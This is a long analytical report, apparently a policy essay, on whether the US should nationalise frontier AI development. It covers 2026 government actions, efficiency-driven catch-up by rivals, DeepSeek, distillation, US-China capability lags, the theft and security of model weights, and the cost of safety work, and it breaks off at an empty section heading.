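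He said this a day after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, having removed him less than two weeks earlier. Mint reports allegations that intense White House lobbying brought about the reversal. If the allegations are true, the president influenced who runs the most important AI chip company without owning any of it. But reversing one dismissal is much easier than requisitioning the company's output for three years.

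The two steps that followed in the autumn gave the government even less formal power. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes the accord as the companies' promise to police themselves, which Trump called "morally binding". It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It may help officials learn more about what happens inside the companies, if the auditors share what they find.

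On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. He had said earlier that he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the armed forces, but it is a task force led by four officials. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not be an AI research laboratory. Its first job is to report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027, on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. It will also review how agencies learn of hacks and other failures. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* notes that its recommendations on responding to such incidents are to rely on existing government powers.

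The force therefore controls no chips. Trump's announcement, quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), gives it the job of coordinating federal efforts. Clayton has said "the risk of not being first is high". The report could recommend a larger government role, but Trump has so far resisted even the smaller step of tighter regulation.

### Would nationalisation help or hinder capability?

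Few supporters of nationalisation argue that it would produce better models. Spencer Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country cannot leave to oligarchs. This is an argument about safety and private power, and someone could accept it while expecting a state programme to be slower. Altman has said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he considers this unlikely on the current path.

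Aschenbrenner argues more from capability, since he thinks only the state can keep the methods from rivals and assemble enough chips and power. An older precedent supports the last point. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim Sung-jae, a professor of business administration, recalls that Congress refused to let Henry Ford take over a dam and factories on the Tennessee River. It later set up the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public company whose cheap electricity helped the region's economy grow. Kim cites the case in favour of public oversight, but it also suggests that a state can build infrastructure well when the technology is mature. Designing a better AI model is less predictable than building dams and power lines.

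Adam Thierer bases his argument against state control on that unpredictability. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, he describes markets as a way of discovering which ideas work. He expects innovation to stagnate under government ownership, even partial, because officials would decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He treats equity stakes as a "soft" form of nationalisation with the same fault.

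Thierer's point is strongest when nobody yet knows the best method. For example, a single programme that committed its chips to one huge pre-training run in 2024 might have missed that year's new post-training techniques. But the companies now repeat one another's experiments because they keep their methods secret, and a merged programme could stop this duplication. It could also give several teams their own chips and let them compete, if its managers were willing to fund approaches they doubted.

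How much the government's record matters depends on who would run the programme. If civil servants hired the researchers and bought the chips through ordinary procurement, Lockwood's objections would apply almost in full. In the joint venture Aschenbrenner imagines, the companies' staff would still do the work, but they would have several times their present compute and officials would choose the goals. None of the state-funded projects so far has tried that arrangement.

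## Whether rivals could catch up with better algorithms

A rival with fewer chips than the leader can try to catch up by using them more efficiently. Developers keep finding ways to match earlier results with less compute, so a smaller rival may be able to train a model next year that only the leader can train today. If efficiency improves fast enough, a state with five or twenty times its rival's compute would have only a short lead.

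The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance can fall quickly. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that training a program to label photographs with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They argue that falling costs spread capabilities to more developers but do not necessarily end the lead of the developer with the most compute.

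### Efficiency helps the leader too

In their model, an investment i buys an amount of compute that depends on hardware prices, and that compute yields a performance p that depends on algorithms. Performance is therefore p = f(i), where f rises over time because chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. As f rises, more developers can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer, including the richest, gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect).

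Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a smaller company and an individual, who all want an ability that appears once performance passes some threshold. The large investor gets it first, then the company, then the individual, by which time the other two are well past it. The large investors in the example are companies, but Pilz and colleagues expect governments might join them.

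The basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that nobody can use an AI model trained by someone else. In practice, the biggest developers have raised their spending fastest and keep many of their methods secret, which widens their lead. A leaked or stolen AI model narrows it, because the recipient doesn't have to pay to train one.

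The leader's advantage also shrinks if there is little performance left to gain. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s. Since then, a developer with more compute has had almost no room to improve, while smaller developers could still catch up. On the slope that Mertens and colleagues measured for exam scores, a leader with five times its rival's compute is 13 points ahead when it scores 50 per cent, about 3 points ahead when it scores 95 per cent, and less than 1 point ahead when it scores 99 per cent.

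However, each task has its own performance ceiling, and a state would care most about tasks that nobody has mastered yet. Pilz and colleagues add that a tiny edge may still win in direct competition, such as automated trading.

### How long the delay would last

Suppose the leader has k times the rival's compute, and efficiency improves g-fold a year. After t years, each unit of compute does what g^t units do today. A rival whose compute stays constant therefore reaches the leader's present level when g^t = k, which gives

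t = ln(k) / ln(g)

If the rival's compute also grows by a factor of c each year, the delay falls to ln(k) / (ln(g) + ln(c)). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. The last two columns below assume the rival's compute grows at that rate.

| Efficiency gain per year (g) | k = 5, constant compute | k = 20, constant compute | k = 5, growing compute | k = 20, growing compute |
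|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 years | 2.7 years | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 6 | 0.9 years | 1.7 years | 0.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 16 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 0.4 years | 0.7 years |
| 60 | 0.4 years | 0.7 years | 0.3 years | 0.5 years |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the lead in compute, so a much larger lead makes the delay only somewhat longer. Going from 5 to 20 times the rival's compute less than doubles the delay. If the United States and China each pooled their chips, the United States would have a 12-fold lead. With a tenfold efficiency gain each year, that lead would last 13 months against a rival whose compute stood still, and about 8 months against one whose compute grew fivefold a year.

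These are the times a rival needs to reach the leader's present level, and the leader will have advanced further by then. If both sides adopt every new method and their compute grows equally fast, the ratio of their effective compute stays at k, and the rival stays behind by the delay in the last two columns. With k = 5 and g = 3, it is always about seven months behind. The leader would have to complete its safety work and gain a decisive advantage within those seven months, even though its lead in compute never shrank.

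To close the gap entirely, the rival has to improve its methods faster than the leader. If the leader's efficiency triples each year while the rival's rises sixfold, the rival offsets a fivefold gap in compute after 2.3 years. If secrecy means the rival gets each new method a year after the leader, the seven-month delay in the example grows to a full year.

### Why estimates run from 3 to 60

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, notes that estimates of g range from 3 to 60. Much of the spread comes from measuring different things.

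The estimate of 3 comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They modified the Chinchilla formula so that the effective size of a model and of its training data grows each calendar year. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they applied this to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold gain per year (range 1.8 to 6.3).

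This estimate covers only pre-training and assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by one of the people who made the estimate, calls that assumption clearly false. The review reports a critic's argument that the true rate might be far lower, and widens the interval to between 1.5 and 64.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used test scores instead of loss, so it captured some of the gains from post-training. It combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of compute from that of methods, it used three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family differ in size but share the same data and algorithms, which shows how much capability rises with compute alone. Attributing the rest of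 the frontier's progress to better methods gave a central estimate of 6.

Ho and colleagues' estimate of the yearly gain from better methods depends heavily on which family of models they used. The estimate is 4-fold with Llama 2 and 20-fold with Llama 3.1, because extra compute seems to have helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so more of the progress is attributed to methods. They do not know why the families differ, and their full range of estimates runs from 1-fold to 50-fold a year.

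*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimates. Scher wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Scher divided an index that averages ten tests into levels, then measured how fast the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each level fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median rate across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60.

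The estimates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. One reason is that the first model to reach a level may have used more compute than it needed. For example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first in the data to reach a score of 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less estimated compute, too soon for better methods in the field to explain the difference. Removing Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1 405B, lowers the average estimate to 44-fold a year but leaves the median at 16-fold. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true value is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

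Test scores may also overstate the gain, because later developers can train specifically for known tests and reasoning models score better partly by using more compute per answer. The measured gain also depends on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that progress looks small when old methods could reach the target with a little more compute, and enormous when they might have needed an almost unlimited amount.

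Scher's figures measure catch-up, which is how quickly others can repeat a result with less compute. Catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know the result is possible, may have learned how the leader did it, and can train on text from existing models, while the leader has no better model to learn from. Mertens and colleagues likewise find that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier. Their 7.5-fold gain from shared methods works out at only about 2.3-fold a year.

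A closed programme would remove some of the help followers now get, so the rows for 16 and 60 in the table are probably too optimistic for its rivals. The rivals would still have their own research and whatever other companies published. Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress across all training, including post-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Even that estimate reflects a period when the public could use most of the best models.

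### Better data or better algorithms

A tenfold gain each year would have made training a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI doubts that algorithms alone could explain this, since the two models are not that different in design. Much of the gain may have come from data. Millidge (2025) argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, and Patel and Han (2026) tested it at small scale in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data* by combining old and new model designs with old and new training text. The simplest reading of their result is that better selection and cleaning of text contributed more than changes to the models between 2019 and 2024.

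Several modest gains can multiply into a large one. The blog post *The Nature of LLM Algorithmic Progress (v2)* compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent small public project that matches its test performance for $73. The post roughly attributes the 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (6-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold), better use of the chips (2.5-fold) and better data (8-fold). The breakdown is a guess, and the author says they have no experience training language models.

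If data matter this much, a rival short of chips can partly catch up by hiring experts to write examples and by filtering text more carefully. It would have to do this without seeing the leader's data.

Some evidence also suggests that better methods have increased what developers can achieve with a fixed amount of compute by less than the high estimates imply. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score a developer could expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tests, estimates based on earlier generations still fit later ones well. In mathematical reasoning, the best expected score kept rising. A rival might therefore catch up quickly in mathematics but still need more compute for other skills.

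### Whether efficiency gains need compute

The catch-up formula assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain.

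The measured gains from the Transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM from 2017 onwards, were much larger. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, so a developer with 30 times the compute got about four times the efficiency gain.

Extending these trends to about 10^22 FLOP, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. Ho and Besiroglu's team had estimated 22,000-fold. By the new estimate, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against training text account for 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Much of the apparently steady invention therefore came from developers getting more out of these two ideas as they made their training runs larger. At 2.1-fold a year, a rival with constant compute would need 2.2 years to overcome a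 fivefold compute gap and four years to overcome a twentyfold one.

The study's main conclusion is extrapolated from much smaller experiments. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the scale the conclusion applies to, and the experiments did not cover training data or reinforcement learning. Even if the result holds, it hurts a university much more than a large state. If a new invention scaled as the Transformer did in the experiments, a leader with 12 times a rival's compute would get a little under three times the rival's efficiency gain.

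*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them. A rival whose compute stayed constant would eventually stop improving, however good its researchers were. Nobody has shown that modern methods behave this way.

A rival also needs compute to discover new methods, though perhaps not much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute went into developing 36 pre-training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A team limited to eight H100s, or to the total compute used to train GPT-2, could have developed half of them. But for innovations that took significant resources, the compute needed doubled every year.

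Counting every method equally may make small teams look more capable than they are, because Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the gain from better algorithms to a couple of innovations. Automated search could help such teams. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) reports that a complete search for better ways to pre-train a language model took thousands of GPU-hours. A cluster of a thousand chips could finish such a search within hours.

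Methods found in small experiments may fail in a large model. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. A rival with few chips can generate plenty of ideas, but it will be slower to learn which of them work in frontier models.

### DeepSeek as a test case

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known example of a developer that got close to the frontier with less compute. It released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1, built on V3, in January 2025. V3's technical report gives the cost of training as $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules.

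These numbers are plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To finish in the reported time, the chips had to run at about a third of their rated 16-bit speed, which is normal.

DeepSeek's report states that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund, had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. If that is right, the final run used about 4 per cent of the chips. DeepSeek later put the additional cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, which also excludes most of the work that made R1 possible.

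How efficient DeepSeek's V3 looks depends on the model it is compared with. It came out 21 months after the original GPT-4 and did better on standard tests with a sixth of the compute, which implies that efficiency rose at least 2.8-fold a year. It came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and beat it on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report with less than a tenth of the compute, which implies a rise of about 350-fold a year. The second figure is so high mainly because Meta used a great deal of compute on a fairly simple design.

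Some of DeepSeek's savings came from its own inventions. One was "multi-head latent attention", which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts and which Millidge considers one of the more important recent changes to model design. V3 also activates only part of the network for each token, an older technique that *The Nature of LLM Algorithmic Progress (v2)* credits with a two- to threefold gain. DeepSeek published its methods, so US companies could use them too. This helped developers that were short of chips, but it did not close the gap in effective compute between DeepSeek and any larger developer that adopted the methods.

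OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which performed similarly on many tests. Epoch AI finds this unsurprising if efficiency improves several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek also learned from other models' outputs. Keeping its methods secret therefore did not protect OpenAI for long. However, o1 was on public sale, so every competitor knew that the approach worked and could study the results. A closed programme might keep even the existence of such a model secret.

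DeepSeek then made large gains without a much bigger pre-training run. On Scher's index, R1 scored between 40 and 45 in January 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 that September. V3.2-Exp's pre-training used an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, only about 15 per cent more than V3's. In Scher's wider data, the first model to score above 65 was xAI's Grok 4, which probably used around a hundred times as much compute. This comparison makes DeepSeek look more efficient than it was, because its figure leaves out post-training and Grok 4's includes a great deal of it. But even with far more compute, xAI reached this level on these tests only 12 weeks before DeepSeek.

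DeepSeek has never treated its efficiency as a substitute for chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. DeepSeek has since obtained Beijing's permission to buy Nvidia's H200.

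## Whether rivals could copy or steal the results

A rival that cannot match the leader's research may still obtain its results. Capabilities spread between developers through six main channels, and a closed programme would block only some of them.

| Channel | What the rival gets | Would a closed programme stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The model itself | Yes |
| Distillation through a public service | Answers to train on | Yes |
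| Published papers | Methods | Yes |
| Staff who move | Methods and practical experience | Partly |
| Theft of weights | The model itself | No |
| Theft of methods | Methods, including unpublished ones | No |

China currently gains little from US open weights, because the leading US companies keep the weights of their best models private. Other countries gain more from open weights, since any state can run the models that Chinese companies release. A closed US programme could not stop these releases, but a closed Chinese programme could, because it would absorb the companies that now publish the strongest open models.

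Methods can spread even when the published details are incomplete. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. But large developers read small ones' papers too, and a rival that learned a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

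Researchers move both ways between the US and China, but most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there. A state could forbid its programme's staff to work for foreign rivals. It would have less control over people who left because they did not want to work for a government, and they would take their knowledge with them.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer train its model on a stronger model's worked solutions instead of finding those solutions through expensive trial and error. The developer needs only an account that gives access to the stronger model and doesn't need its weights.

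DeepSeek's experiments with R1 show that abilities transfer unevenly from one model to another. The company trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's answers. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 94 per cent on competition mathematics problems, compared with 97 for R1, and 62 per cent on graduate-level science questions, compared with 72. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 84 per cent in mathematics but only 34 per cent in science, where guessing would give 25. Epoch AI finds that distillation saved several times the pre-training compute on the science questions and a far larger multiple on the mathematics.

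In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By Epoch AI's estimate, MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, about 25 times as many as it takes to distil R1. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency made a broader accusation, saying that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced US models in "aggressive, malicious and targeted" campaigns (*As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, The Korea Times, 2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

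No source has measured how much of that progress distillation explains. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy and tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. Distilled models may do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse on others. Epoch AI also cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that a model usually needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings.

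Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October and that US developers now obscure their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful to copy. It estimates that the Chinese lag, currently three to six months, could grow to about nine. But the US government was also making it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips elsewhere in Asia, and Z.ai reportedly delayed releases because it had too few chips. If the gap widens, it will be hard to tell whether the obstacles to copying or the limits on chips were responsible.

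A government can also cut off access to a model that is on sale. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Anthropic later put its top models back on sale. While such a ban lasts, rivals cannot collect new answers from the models, but they keep the ones they already have.

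### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI and two government bodies publish the most detailed estimates of the lag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, covered a wider range of abilities in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The newest figure below comes from *Open-weight models*, a page that collects Epoch AI's findings.

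| Source | Models behind the frontier | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese models | General ability | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
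| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag depends on a lenient rule. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An open model counted as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of random resamplings of the scores. Requiring the open model's actual score to be higher raises the lag to six months. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

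AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, in 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on that test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

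CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 comes from a statistical model that scores AI models on one scale even when they have not all taken the same tests. The estimate puts GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Developers' own estimates can be more favourable. DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind the frontier, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

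### The effect of Kimi K3

These lags looked out of date after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. K3 ranked third on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that US policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a 6-to-12-month lead, and suggested that this lead might have collapsed. By mid-September, newer US models had pushed K3 down to ninth, according to The Korea Times.

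A joint government test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found a much larger gap in hacking. Models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. K3 scored 32 per cent. The leading US models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best US models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

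The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results. This is plausible because US companies' public services refuse many hacking requests, giving rivals few good answers to copy. A shortage of compute could also explain them. The comparison is limited because the testers switched off the US models' safety filters and K3's overall cyber rating is based on a single set of tasks.

A model that trails in the hardest attacks can still be good enough for most work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. If a state's advantage depends on ordinary economic work, a rival with such a model might already have most of what it needs.

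### Why public tests may understate the gap

In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 came much closer to GPT-5.5 on a public test than on a private one. GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent to GPT-5.5's 81 on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, but 42 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs from one language to another. Anyone can train a model for a test whose questions are public, but the two tests also set different tasks, so such training may not explain the whole difference.

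*How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compared public and private tests more broadly and found that the public ones understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Poor hosting might explain part of this, because private testers often use outside companies to run the open models, and some may run them badly. Poor hosting is less likely to explain the PortBench result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers and checked the set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two other tests.

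Differences in scores also shrink when models approach the top of a test. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the US lead at a record low of 3 per cent in October, based on scores of 83.4 and 81.1 on the public test LiveBench. Less than two months later, Tom's Hardware reported that the best US model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese one 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, and new US models had come out, so the lead may not have grown that much.

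Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations consistently showed Chinese models behind over the past year, even though commentators kept describing China as catching up or winning. The general lag looks closer to seven or eight months than to four.

### What the lags cannot tell us about a closed programme

These lags all arose while the public could use most frontier models and rivals could learn a good deal about how they worked, so they do not show how long a closed state programme would stay ahead. The lags also run from one release date to another, which leaves out the time that both the leader's and the follower's models spent inside a company before release.

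Withholding access should lengthen the lag. For a rough estimate, suppose that distillation saves a rival two-thirds of its compute, in line with Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving. Without distillation, the rival needs three times as much effective compute to reach the same level. If its methods become three times as efficient each year and its compute grows fivefold, it makes up the difference in ln(3)/ln(15) years, or about five months. A seven-month lag would become a year. If export controls kept the rival's compute constant, the extra delay would be a year and the lag about 19 months.

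Secrecy about what the models can do might also slow rivals. Without a public release like o1's to show what works, a rival might spend months on an approach the programme had already found useless.

A closed programme would also give rivals a much stronger reason to steal. A Chinese company can now buy access to a model close to the best in the world, so it has less to gain from a risky operation to copy the weights. If the state withdrew that access, theft would be the quickest way left to catch up.

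### One project as a single target

Merging the laboratories would give spies fewer targets. If five companies each had a 20 per cent chance of having their best model stolen in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 per cent. A single project with the same security would face a 20 per cent risk. But rivals would direct all their effort at that project, and a successful thief would get the combined methods of all five companies.

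A rival that steals a model's weights has a model as good as the leader's at once, without having to train it. The rival still needs chips to run it, so with a twelfth of the leader's compute it could run only about a twelfth as many copies. The leader also moves ahead again with its next model, unless the rival can steal that one too. Stolen training methods take longer to help, because the rival has to train its own model, but they save compute in every later training run.

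The weights are easier to guard than the methods in one respect, their size. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2.8 terabytes. A thief could copy it in about six hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. If the programme limited all outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, the copy would take more than eight months. That limit would not protect the methods, because a researcher can remember the important ones or write them on a few pages.

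According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, which the consultancy Gladstone AI published in April 2025, the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading US laboratories. The claim relies heavily on interviews with unnamed people. Insiders told Gladstone's researchers that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and one said colleagues joked that theirs was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because so much of its work was being spied on.

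The study also lists public cases of theft and attempted theft. A former Google engineer took AI trade secrets for the benefit of Chinese companies, a Chinese hacking group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, and state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft key that opened customers' encrypted data. These cases are good evidence that China tries to steal from AI and cloud companies and sometimes succeeds. None involved the weights of a frontier model, and according to the study, most laboratories have since improved their security somewhat.

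The measured lags are weak evidence against regular theft of weights. If Chinese companies already had the best US models, they would have little reason to query Claude millions of times through fake accounts. However, an intelligence service might keep stolen weights from its country's companies to avoid revealing that it had them.

### What protection against a state would require

*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes five levels of security that RAND researchers have defined for AI models. The first keeps out amateurs. The fifth, SL5, would have to withstand the world's most capable espionage organisations, some with more than 1,000 staff and years to work on one target. While hackers attacked the network, other teams might recruit employees, tamper with hardware before delivery, or study a building's power use and radio emissions for clues about the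 model inside.

To reach SL5, a programme would need data centres like the sealed rooms where US agencies handle their most secret material, with armed guards, no personal devices and no connection to outside networks. It would also need to check its components for hidden flaws. Many data-centre parts come from China, and the Gladstone study estimates that replacing those suppliers would take years. The study recommends building a new site with security designed in from the start. A government that took over existing data centres would have its chips sooner but would inherit the sites' security weaknesses.

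Withholding public access makes a model somewhat easier to protect. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable way to ensure that outsiders cannot extract the weights of an AI system connected to the internet. Researchers have recovered part of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. A programme that kept its model offline would avoid this risk, but the risk would return if thousands of soldiers and officials needed to use the model over a network.

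Vetting could slow the programme before it started. A standard US government background check can take months or years, and by one count nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, expected that engineers told to move to rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Engineers who did join the programme might need a second person's approval for any sensitive task, a rule that the National Security Agency introduced after Edward Snowden's leaks.

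Nevo thinks critics exaggerate this burden, because most laboratory staff do not need direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. His argument works well for weights but less well for methods, which many more researchers have to know. The usual way to protect such knowledge is to tell each person only what their task requires. That would give up much of the benefit of merging the laboratories, because researchers could not freely share what their former employers had hidden from one another.

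No source has measured how much strict security would slow a frontier programme. Suppose that a year's work under strict security produced the progress that used to take ten months, while a rival kept to the old pace. The rival would gain two months a year and erase a seven-month lead in three and a half years. Strict security would still be worthwhile if weaker security would let the rival steal the model sooner, but only if the programme could turn its lead into a lasting advantage within those three and a half years.

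## What making the models safe would cost the leader

A closed programme that kept rivals from copying its models would still have to make sure the models behaved as intended. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work for this reason in 2026, which gives some idea of how much of its lead a developer can lose to safety work.

### What the alignment tax includes

For a developer with a fixed budget and deadline, the alignment tax is the gap in capability between the best model it could build if it ignored safety and the best safe model it could build. The gap can arise because safety work uses compute and staff that would otherwise have gone to capability, because safety training makes the finished model less able, or because the developer has to wait for tests and repairs.

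All of these can be converted into time. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as assumed earlier, a developer that gives a tenth of its compute to safety is about two weeks behind where it would have been, and one that gives a fifth is about a month behind. The delay stays constant as long as the share doesn't change.

Good researchers are harder to replace than chips. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of employees to safety and security work and will move more than 100 others. That many people would be a large part of the few hundred core researchers Aschenbrenner imagines in a national project.

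Safety training can take little compute, and it can even improve the model. Ouyang and colleagues used only about 2 per cent of GPT-3's original training compute to teach it to follow instructions, and the contractors' preferences suggest that this made the model more useful as well as more obedient. The training did lower scores on some tests of reading and translation, and mixing in some of the original training text recovered only part of the loss. Whether safety training makes a model better or worse overall can therefore depend on what the developer wants from it. An army that wants agents to stay within their orders, for example, would count some safety training as an improvement.

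### Measurements on reasoning models

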